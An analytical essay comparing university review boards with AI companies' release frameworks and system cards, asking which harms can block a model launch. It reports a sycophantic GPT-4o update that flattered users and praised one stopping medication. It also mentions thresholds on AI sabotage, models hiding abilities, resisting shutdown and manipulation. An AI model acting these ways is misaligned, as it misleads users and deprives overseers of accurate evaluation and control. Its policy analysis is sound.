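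The department plans to widen exemptions in its revision of the Common Rule. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reports that the department also wants to redefine "undue influence", the improper pressure from which boards must protect people such as prisoners and the poor. Gill, who opposes the administration, sees this as an attack on informed consent. She may be right, but that depends largely on the proposed text, which the department had not published when she wrote in September 2026. Exempting the lecturer from applying would not harm commuters, but a looser definition of undue influence could seriously harm a prisoner, who may agree to a dangerous trial because he thinks it will please the parole board.

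## What AI companies' reviews count as harm

A review board can refuse a trial because of what it might do to one prisoner, whereas AI companies' published rules for releasing a model mostly begin with disasters that could kill thousands of people. Companies also test how their models answer suicidal users, whether the models rely on stereotypes, and whether they will help with surveillance, but companies have seldom published a score on these tests that would stop a release.

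A harm is launch-blocking if it can stop or delay a release under a company's own rules. Suppose a company's current model responds well to 99.5 percent of test messages from suicidal users, and its new model to 98 percent. If the company has a rule that no model may score below 99 percent, it has to improve the new model before releasing it. If it measures the harm but has no such rule, it can publish the lower score and release the model on schedule.

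Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of company document. A frontier safety framework lists the dangerous abilities a company looks for and what it will do if a model has them. A company publishes a system card with a particular model to report that model's test results.

### Anthropic's long list and its short one

In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a list of the harms it tries to prevent: physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, and harm to people's autonomy. The list is close to the one the National Commission gave review boards in the 1970s. Anthropic uses it to write rules for users, design tests and look for misuse, but it doesn't include a level of psychological or economic harm at which Anthropic must delay a release.

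The company's rules for its gravest decisions cover much less. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, deals with catastrophic risks "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It has four thresholds:

- **Known weapons.** The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
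- **Novel weapons.** The model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon as damaging as Covid-19.
- **Sabotage.** People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or AI is helping to double the pace of AI progress.

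Anthropic adds that other risks matter too, and that it deals with them through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

Crossing one of these thresholds doesn't automatically stop a release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy's first version committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises to explain in regular reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks. It commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though it would "strongly consider" pausing in others.

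Anthropic argues that if it stopped development alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. A hospital can't defend a dangerous drug trial to its review board by arguing that another hospital would run it anyway.

In practice, a threshold more often changes who gets a model and in what form. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. A review board does something similar when it approves a study on condition that the researcher changes the plan.

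The system cards cover far more kinds of harm than the policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes tests on child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias, stereotypes and elections. But a bad result on these tests seems to have much less effect on the release. Three cards from 2026 reported that a model had got worse in some way:

- Fable 5, in June, had regressed on suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes how the company dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.
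- Fable 5.1, on September 1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.
- Opus 5.5, on September 22, had regressed in long conversations about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

Anthropic released all three. This may have been reasonable, since a small drop on one test can come with improvements on others, and Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor in conversations about biological weapons. Better instructions can also solve a problem without retraining the model. But the instructions in Anthropic's app don't protect someone who uses the model through another company's product, unless that company writes similar ones.

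The tests also examine only what a model writes, so they don't measure its effects on the people who read it. A model can respond well to every simulated message about suicide and still leave some real users worse off after six months of daily conversation. A company would need trials of the kind described earlier to find out. Some physical harms are hard to see because of where the relevant results appear. The Fable 5.1 card reports healthcare scores in its capabilities chapter, so a reader who wants to know how often the model might give dangerous medical advice has to look among the results for coding and chart reading.

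Anthropic relies heavily on judgment even when it assesses catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the latest card, complains that these assessments "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes". Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and it then decides whether they are high enough to cross a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he wants the company to state in advance what number would cross the threshold. Review boards have the same difficulty deciding what counts as "minimal risk".

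### OpenAI's five entry tests

OpenAI decides more explicitly which risks deserve a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. As The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains, a risk has to pass all five of these tests:

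1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can describe how the ability would lead to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can test for the ability in a way that closely tracks the potential for harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm would reach the scale in the definition.
4. **Net new.** Without advanced AI, nobody could already do the same damage at that scale or for that cost.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could put it right.

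Help with making a deadly virus easily passes all five. A harder case is a chatbot that occasionally drives a vulnerable user to attempt suicide. If this happened to one user in 100,000, then with 800 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in October 2025, it would happen to 8,000 people, which is enough to count as severe. It is also plausible, any deaths would be irremediable, and the harm is arguably new at that scale.

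The risk of suicide would probably fail the test of measurability. Ruling out such a small risk would take an enormous study, as it would for questions about suicide in schools. OpenAI can test how a model answers messages about suicide, but nobody knows how closely the scores track the number of deaths. The risk would stay off the tracked list because it is hard to detect, even though it is as large as the risks on the list.

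Slow harms are less likely to meet the last test. If millions of people gradually came to prefer a chatbot to their friends, no single day would be a disaster, and the company could change the model later, though that might not restore the friendships.

The tests have sensible purposes. A company can't enforce a threshold it can't measure, and a framework that tracked every conceivable harm might end up like review boards that spend weeks on harmless questionnaires. But because a risk must pass all five tests, the framework treats one that fails only on measurability the same as one that fails them all. A separate, simpler rule for such risks would be better.

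A company can also release a model that its tests have shown to be dangerous. OpenAI had previously said that it would not release a model with more than a "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reported. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company then dropped the low and medium levels and kept only "high" and "critical". It can now release a model with high capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called that standard "super vague" and couldn't tell how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

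Other experts praised the clearer categories. The new framework also named risks that OpenAI would study without setting thresholds, such as a model that hides its abilities or tries to prevent its own shutdown. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. It published a second document that month to show how its practices match the law in California and Europe.

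### Persuasion, dropped by one company and added by another

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a fourth category, persuasion. The company tested GPT-4o for persuasion in 2024 and rated it medium. In April 2025 it removed the category and planned to handle persuasion through its rules for users, which restrict political campaigning, and by watching for misuse after release.

Five months later, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, did the opposite and announced a new threshold for "harmful manipulation" (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company defines such manipulation as the misuse of a manipulative model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high.

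The two companies were looking at much the same ability, so they differ mostly in what they require of a risk before they track it. People can change their minds back, so persuasion doesn't fit well with OpenAI's test of irremediable harm. But a voter who realizes in December that a chatbot misled her in November can't change her vote. The persuasion experiments described earlier don't settle the matter, because covert and open arguments had such different effects.

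Google DeepMind at least tests manipulation on human beings. Its researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to use no AI, talk to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, or talk to a model without those instructions (Google DeepMind, 2026). Afterwards, the researchers measure the participants' attitudes again, observe their behavior and debrief them. The company measures both how well the manipulation works and how often the model attempts it, but still calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory".

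Anthropic has used simulated people instead. Its scaling policy has no threshold for manipulation, but its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers both manipulation and cyberattacks. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on running a covert influence campaign, a version without the usual safety training scored in the range for the second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test had become so easy that it no longer separated strong models from each other, and the company went on to release Mythos 5.1.

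Both objections to the test are fair, but they leave the company without a good measurement of the risk, and a result in the dangerous range offers little reassurance. The obvious remedy is to run an experiment on people, as Google DeepMind did. The researchers would be deliberately manipulating volunteers, so they would have to think about consent, deception and debriefing, as Milgram's critics did.

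The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, dates from April 2026. It still lists manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and has a second group of thresholds for automated research and misaligned models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, praises the lower "tracked" levels that the company added but criticizes the new governance section as thin and the whole framework as too dependent on internal judgment.

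### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's best-known change to its release rules came from a failure that none of its thresholds covered. On April 25, 2025, ten days after publishing the new framework, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when they were angry, impulsive or plainly wrong. People posted conversations in which it praised terrible business ideas and, in one case, a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

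The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that during training it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so this reward seems to have weakened the one that had kept flattery in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did a trial in which a small number of users tried the new model. But some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly "off". Although the company had been discussing sycophancy for a while, none of its pre-release tests measured it, so nobody could quantify the testers' unease. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and released the update, which it later admitted was the wrong call.

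The testers understandably lost the argument, since they had only a vague feeling to set against the other side's data. But the data came from people saying what they liked, which is a bad way to detect flattery because the people it harms enjoy it. Milgram's survey of his subjects had a similar weakness.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. These problems include deception, unreliability, hallucination (stating false things as fact) and personality. It also promised to build tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to people who try out a model by talking to it. In October 2025 OpenAI, which had long tested for suicide and self-harm, added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide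 to its standard safety tests for future models.

OpenAI's new rule on sycophancy is the clearest case of a company treating a psychological harm as a reason to block a launch, though the rule sits outside the company's framework. Sycophancy would fail at least one of the framework's five entry tests, since OpenAI could undo the update within days. OpenAI also didn't publish a threshold for how much flattery would stop a release, so the rule works only if the people who decide are willing to disappoint users because a few testers are uneasy.

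### Which harms can stop a release

Two other large developers, Microsoft and Meta, published frameworks in February 2025. Both cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Microsoft's also covers radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced autonomy. Meta wrote that it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk level until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing one that reached "critical".

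Microsoft also has an older process for what it calls sensitive uses, which applies more to products than to models. Staff must report a planned use of AI if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Reviewers can then impose conditions or advise against the project. These criteria are closer to a review board's idea of harm than anything in the frontier frameworks.

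Google has at least one firm rule about ordinary harm too. It reported in its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro that the model had met the "required launch thresholds" for child safety, but it didn't publish the thresholds.

The table sorts the companies' rules and tests by the kinds of harm that review boards consider. The entries for Microsoft and Meta are based on documents from 2025 and earlier.

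| Harm | Can stop or delay a release | Measured, with no published blocking score | Outside the release rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Weapons that could kill thousands (all five companies) | Requests about illegal drugs; accuracy of medical answers (Anthropic) | Rare injuries to single users |
| Psychological | Sycophancy and other faults of behaviour (OpenAI); child safety (Google); products that could cause psychological injury (Microsoft) | Answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders (Anthropic); emotional reliance (OpenAI) | How users fare over months or years |
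| Privacy | Products that threaten human rights (Microsoft); products that fail a privacy review (Meta) | Help with tracking and surveillance (Anthropic) | Guesses about people who never used the model |
| Group | No threshold in any of the five frameworks | Stereotypes and political bias (Anthropic) | Groups that no test names; interests that a community shares |
| Societal | Major cyberattacks (all five, Anthropic through its compliance framework); manipulation (Google DeepMind); runaway automated research (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | Election integrity; influence campaigns (Anthropic) | Job losses; a slow decline in trust |

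The companies' priorities are almost the reverse of the Common Rule's, which puts the individual subject first. Their frameworks mainly address harm to the world, whether from people misusing a model or from the model's own actions. They leave most harm to individuals to tests that have no passing score. Anthropic weighs a model's risks to the world against its benefits to the world, which avoids the lopsided comparison that Schwartz criticized in the federal rule.

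The lack of a threshold for job losses is easier to defend than the lack of one for group harm. Nobody could predict the job losses a single model would cause well enough to set a threshold, and a university panel that reviews research for its effects on society has the same problem. But bias tests already produce scores, so a company that wanted group harm to block a launch could choose a minimum score.

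### Who reviews, and how much a machine decides

AI companies decide on releases internally, without the outside member that every review board must have. Under Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft each risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, decide whether it is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its mission. Approval from the board and the trust is required only if a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway. At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

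The people deciding therefore have a large stake in the answer, and a review board would disqualify them for that. Anthropic has some safeguards against this conflict of interest. It promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and won't use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

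Meta went furthest in automating review. In May 2025 NPR, the US public radio network, reported on internal documents in which the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Staff had previously reviewed most new Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp features for privacy risks and other harms before release. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people, among other areas. It told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated ones.

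There is a good case for this, since most changes to an app are trivial and the US government once proposed a similar questionnaire for studies that might be exempt. But exempt research belongs to narrow categories with a long record, whereas Meta's product teams change features that billions of people use. The team that wants to launch a product also supplies the answers that determine whether it counts as low-risk. If 50 of a year's 10,000 changes were dangerous and teams misdescribed a fifth of those, ten dangerous changes would go out without human review. Meta could estimate the real figure by having people check a random sample of the automatic approvals.

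Human reviewers can fail just as badly. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. The reviewers had certainly considered harm to children, because the same document restricted how far such conversations could go. But almost nobody outside the company would accept the limits they approved, and an ordinary parent on the panel might have told them so.

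### What outsiders can see

Anthropic ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 itself, and the public knows the results largely because the company chose to publish them. Outside evaluators could provide a check, but they depend on the companies for access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

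Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared for their trade secrets, particularly if evaluators worked inside their offices and later joined a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and the talks were still going on when it published its report in October.

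The companies' worry is reasonable, since an evaluator who learned how a model was trained could be very valuable to a competitor. But the same facts may show how dangerous the model is. If a laboratory's training method makes its models good at hiding their abilities, the method is both a trade secret and the most important thing an evaluator could report.

This has already affected what the public can learn. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published an estimate, based on internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Anthropic sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling of the pace. Mowshowitz, who gives METR's figure as roughly 1.9, objected that Anthropic should have treated Mythos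 5.2 as crossing that threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

That announcement could give outsiders more access. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete version and publish their own comments, including on whether the redactions were fair. But the company could argue that no existing model has crossed the threshold, since it based the announcement on future ones. For other models, it only promises to "work toward" such reviews, unless the trust asks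 for one.

### Pressure from Brussels and Washington

The European Union has done the most to widen the list of harms. Its AI Act places special duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Under the code, a company must always assess four systemic risks, meaning risks that could spread widely through society: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It may release a model only if it judges these risks acceptable.

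Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation for the European market, even though it removed persuasion from its own framework. Anthropic wrote its compliance framework partly to meet the EU's requirements, which helps explain why that framework covers manipulation when Anthropic's scaling policy doesn't.

The code also requires companies to look for other systemic risks. In doing so, they must consider a much longer list that includes public mental health, privacy, discrimination and democratic processes. Every row of the table appears on that list in some form. But each company decides whether anything on it is a systemic risk of its model, and can leave out a harm it considers too small or too local. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to check these decisions. It can now evaluate models, restrict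 their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

The American government has concentrated on who reviews AI. On September 29, 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

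An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, but has little to check if the company promised nothing about a harm such as users' emotional dependence. The standards due in January could fill that gap by listing the harms that the companies' controls must cover, or they could require only that each company have a written procedure and follow it.

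## Choosing which harms an AI review should cover

A list of harms for AI companies to control could borrow much from institutional review boards, which have classified harms for half a century. Borrowing makes sense only if reviewing a product is enough like reviewing a study. Advance review of research depends on four premises: reviewers can foresee harm from a description, researchers can identify the people at risk and ask for their consent, reviewers are independent of those who profit, and delay does less damage than review prevents. None of these is fully true even at universities. AI makes some of them less true, but it also gives reviewers tools that university boards lack.

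### Whether the comparison holds

A university board has to foresee a study's harms from a written plan, while an AI company's reviewers can examine the model itself before its release. They can send it thousands of test messages, watch what happens after release, and withdraw it if it does damage.

Testing doesn't reveal every harm. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, draws on eight interviews and on workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions. It concludes that many harms from AI research become evident only in later stages, and that a single committee will struggle to predict bias or misuse. There can also be little time to reconsider, as when less than a year passed between the first research on making images from text and the first commercial products. The institute therefore wants committees to review high-risk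 research more than once, for example when researchers collect the data and again when they publish.

Frequent updates make any single approval less useful. Suppose a company changes its chatbot 50 times a year, and each change has a 1-in-1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault. Each change looks safe on its own, but the chance of at least one serious fault during the year is about 5 percent. With 500 changes, it is about 39 percent. A university researcher normally needs the board's approval before changing an approved study, but a committee that applied this rule to a chatbot would have time for little else. Automated tests can run on every version, but they catch only the faults they were written to detect. OpenAI, for example, had no test for flattery when it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

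A company can ask the people at risk a question on 50 million screens in an afternoon, which no university can do, but getting considered answers is harder. Facebook treated signing up for its service as consent to research. In MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You*, the education researcher Rey Junco argues that researchers should emphasize consent more, so that users can decide what they take part in.

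Reviewers can't consult people who don't use the product, such as an ex-wife whom a user describes to a chatbot. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that researchers who collect data from the web often can't tell whose data they have. It cites a study on recognizing members of China's Uighur minority from their faces, which passed ethics review because the researchers had taken the images from the internet and so, under the rules, were not studying human subjects. Consent can't protect people like these, so reviewers have to consider their interests.

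Of the premises behind university review, the independence of reviewers fits AI companies worst. "You need someone on that review board who can't get fired," Junco said of Facebook's reviewers. University boards don't fully meet this standard either, since most of their members may work for the university, which gains money and prestige from research. But a chemist on the board seldom profits from a psychologist's study, while a company's employees may all depend on the same product. The Ada Lovelace Institute also reports that many corporate committees keep their processes and decisions private and bind outside experts with strict non-disclosure agreements. A committee that depends on a product's success has a reason to leave expensive harms off the list of those it reviews.

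**Delay.** The clinics that Lee Green and his colleagues studied took a median of 286 days to approve a low-risk study. At a company, review can delay fixes as well as harmful updates. If an update would prevent ten serious injuries a week, 40 people could be injured during a four-week review. But a bad update can reach millions of people on its first day.

A gradual release avoids much of this dilemma. The company gives the update to 1 percent of users, watches for problems and then expands, so a fault harms about a hundredth as many people while the company is finding it. This works well for faults that appear quickly but badly for emotional dependence, which may take months to develop. It doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the company can't take back the copies.

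There are also practical reasons not to have the existing boards review AI. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), from Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and charities, lists the gaps in what the US rules cover. It adds that countries run their boards differently and that extending the system to AI would take a great deal of money and staff. These are good arguments against using the existing boards, but a new body could have a different remit.

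### Committees of employees

In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), the law professor Ryan Calo proposed such a body a year before the public learned of Facebook's News Feed experiment. He worried that companies would use data to exploit people at their weakest, for example by advertising junk food to a dieter at the hour when her willpower usually fails. He noted that an academic needs a board's approval even for an experiment meant to help people, while a company can use the same techniques to profit at the expense of thousands of customers without anyone's approval.

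Calo didn't want to put companies under the academic rules, because companies have to work fast, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. He proposed that the government or the industry commission a statement of principles, like *The Belmont Report*, and that each company that studied consumers on a large scale set up a small committee of employees trained in fields such as law and engineering. The committee would fast-track projects clearly intended to benefit consumers and look harder at others, such as a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through commercials before they demand a refund.

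Calo admitted that companies would have many chances to game the system. A more basic problem is that good intentions are a poor guide to harm. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings. A committee could easily have seen this as an attempt to give people what they wanted, and might have fast-tracked the sycophantic update. The scheme would at least have left a record of the decision. In Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*, Calo says that Facebook would have fared better with "a set of established criteria" and a record of when and why it had approved the experiment.

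Facebook set up something similar in October 2014. Its executive Mike Schroepfer conceded, in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study* (2014), that the experiment would have benefited from review by "a wider and more senior group of people". The new guidelines that Facebook announced required enhanced review for research on particular groups, on "deeply personal" matters such as emotions, or with academic partners. Jackman (2016), in *Research review at Facebook*, describes how the process worked two years later:

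1. An employee proposes a study to a research lead, who knows the field and has training in research ethics.
2. The lead can quickly approve routine work, such as testing the size or colour of a button.
3. The lead sends studies of particular groups or deeply personal topics to five experts, and may send them anything else.
4. The five weigh the benefits against the risks, often with advice from other experts, and the study starts only when all of them agree.

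The last step gave each of the five a veto, which is stricter than a university board's majority vote. But all five were Facebook employees, and the company declined to identify them, according to the Benton Institute. The process also depended on a manager noticing that a topic was sensitive.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2014), in *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*, doubted that more review would necessarily be better and feared that Facebook was copying "an unhealthy system". She pointed out that boards make mistakes both by approving bad studies and by blocking good ones. She asked whether Facebook's reviewers had any training in research ethics, and whether its scientists could appeal.

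Facebook's suggestion that it should have considered methods other than an experiment alarmed Meyer most. A company that gives a new feed to half its users and keeps the old one for the rest can find out whether the new feed makes people miserable. If it gives everyone the new feed instead, each user who gets it runs the same risk, and the company learns much less. Meyer wanted reviewers to ask how much risk a study adds, whatever its method.

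*Untangling research and practice*, an essay on the same affair, argues that critics who focused on the missing review board and consent forms overlooked people's discomfort with Facebook's ordinary practices. It also argues that ethics should not treat corporate research and corporate practice differently. This is persuasive because Facebook was already adjusting the feed all the time. An AI review should therefore cover product changes, whether or not anyone calls them research.

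### Risk groups, vetoes and drug regulation

Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, took her main model from biosafety committees, which review genetic engineering in laboratories. They sort organisms into four risk groups and apply stricter review to the more dangerous ones. Jordan proposed four similar groups for AI:

| Group | Effect on people or animals | One of her examples | Usual review |
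|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to welfare or decision-making | A game that adjusts to the player | Notify the committee |
| 2 | Limited interference, which people can prevent or correct | Autocorrect that weakens people's grammar | Local approval |
| 3 | Significant interference | A machine that forms emotional bonds | Local and federal review |
| 4 | Irreparable interference | A superintelligence that copies itself beyond control | Local and federal review |

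Some work, such as classroom demonstrations on isolated systems, would be exempt. Each committee would have at least seven members, including one from outside the institution and eventually one to represent the AI.

Fixed groups could make decisions more consistent, as Jordan intended. She also warned about rigid procedures, capture by powerful interests and the lack of appeals. But such a scheme could easily expand. If her second group requires a committee to approve research on autocorrect because people might forget their grammar, the committee will soon be as busy as the boards that review bus questionnaires. The groups also give little guidance on a leak of private messages, because they concern people's welfare, abilities and sense of self.

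The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2022 report recommends that committees consider still more, including effects on society and the environment. Its workshop participants also raised the working conditions of people who label data. But the institute says that committee members are often unpaid and short of time and training, and that no framework exists to help them judge whether a project justifies the computing power it uses. It recommends more funding, but that wouldn't settle how much electricity a better translation program is worth.

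*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much shorter list of harms and more power for reviewers. Research institutions would have a protected right to veto the transfer or deployment of AI, though not research or publication. Only certain dangers would trigger the veto, such as credible military use, surveillance of marginalized groups or breaches of international law. A committee would decide, with appeals and protection against retaliation. In surveillance cases, members of the affected communities would have as much say as the technical experts.

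The paper supports the proposal with a small mathematical model. If *n* organizations share responsibility for a system, and each additional one coordinates with probability α, the enforceable share of responsibility is α^(n−1)/n. This is about 13 percent with the paper's default values of six organizations and α = 0.95. The model also includes competing institutions that choose how much restraint to show on a scale from 0 to 1. With the default values, they settle at 0.15.

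Sahoo and colleagues model a veto by setting the enforceable share to 100 percent and restraint to whatever level the veto imposes, so their model assumes that a veto works. A real veto committee could make mistakes or give in to pressure. Sahoo and colleagues accept that hostile interests might capture one and that researchers need to study actual vetoes. They also cite biomedical review boards as a successful precedent, although nobody has measured whether those boards protect people. Their short list of triggers is more convincing because it gives the committee an obvious place to stop.

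Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas propose a model closer to the review boards in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026). They would keep the EU AI Act's risk tiers but have expert boards assign systems to them case by case, so that the categories could change through precedent. They would also extend protection beyond human subjects to direct users, third parties a system acts on, and whole populations.

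Boards would then consider harm to the ex-wife and the Uighurs. But "populations" could include nearly everyone, so the boards would still need limits. Precedent works only if boards publish their decisions. The panel that investigated the Tuskegee study also wanted decisions published, but Congress kept the local boards. AI companies would probably resist publication to protect their trade secrets.

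The same three authors take drug regulation as a second model. Researchers for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) also considered it, interviewing 20 experts about whether the Food and Drug Administration's methods would suit foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build products. The agency's methods are attractive because it has long experience with new products that could do severe damage.

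The FDA's experience with AI is less encouraging. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that the agency now judges neural networks with billions of parameters by procedures designed for catheters and leg braces, and that the result is "leaky". Unlike a drug, a chatbot may also change soon after approval. Eto, Miller, Lifson and colleagues (2026) describe a similar mismatch at traditional review boards, where healthcare AI can lead to gaps in risk assessment and delays. They recommend matching oversight to a project's stage of development and its potential effect on people.

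### Seven rules for scope

Most of these proposals focus more on who should review AI than on which harms the reviewers should count. The history of the boards suggests some rules for choosing those harms, though each has a drawback.

**A harm should be defined by what would show that it happened.** In 1979 NIH was still defending the review of surveys without naming a survey that had caused distress. If officials had first said what would count as evidence, such as more distress than in people who answered blander questions, researchers could have run the necessary experiments decades earlier. A company might misuse this rule to ignore harms that are hard to measure, such as a very small increase in suicides. Reviewers should therefore ask what the evidence would look like, even if collecting it would take an enormous trial. If nobody can describe such evidence, reviewers cannot tell whether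 their safeguards work.

A company should state how much additional harm it will accept and what baseline it will use. Seema Shah's survey found that board chairs put the same allergy skin test in three different categories of risk. They had no figure for "minimal" risk and no settled idea of whose daily life to compare the test with. Comparing each version of a product with a fixed one, or with not having the feature, prevents small increases in harm from compounding. If each version is instead compared with the last and may be 2 percent more harmful, then after 50 versions the product can be 2.7 times as harmful without breaking the rule.

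**Harms to society should count whenever benefits to society do.** The 1981 regulation let boards count the good a study's findings might do but not the harm, and Schwartz objected to this. A company does the same if it justifies a release by the diseases AI may cure but leaves out the jobs it may destroy. The argument against counting social harms is that reviewers forecast badly and may judge a project's politics instead of its risks, as boards apparently did with the invented proposals on hiring discrimination. A university board can't avoid this problem by ignoring effects on society altogether, because benefits to society are often the reason for a study. A company can, because a product usually benefits its own users, which is a reason to release it even if the review leaves out both diffuse benefits and diffuse harms. Dangers such as help with biological weapons should keep their own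 thresholds, whatever benefits the company claims.

**Reviewers should check for rights violations separately from harm.** Laud Humphreys guarded his list of names and probably harmed none of the men on it, but he still deceived the ones he interviewed. Reviewers who only counted injuries would have found nothing wrong. But the definition of rights can expand just as the definition of harm did, until even a new software menu could count as a violation of a user's autonomy. A company could also claim that users consented to everything by accepting its terms of service. A short list of prohibited practices would limit both problems. It could include deceiving people about what the system does, using their disclosures for a purpose they don't know about, and giving them no practical way to refuse.

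**Every harm left out needs an owner.** The National Commission suggested that boards could advise their institutions about long-range effects. The 1981 regulation dropped that suggestion and gave the job to nobody else. A company may have good reasons to keep job losses out of its release decisions, but it should say who is monitoring those losses. Cynics will say that an owner without power is just an excuse. Sahoo and colleagues use the term "laundering" for a similar problem, in which documents about a risk replace action. The owner therefore needs a deadline for reporting and the authority to reopen a decision. For a harm as broad as a decline in public trust, the right owner may be a government agency, though the agency may not want the responsibility.

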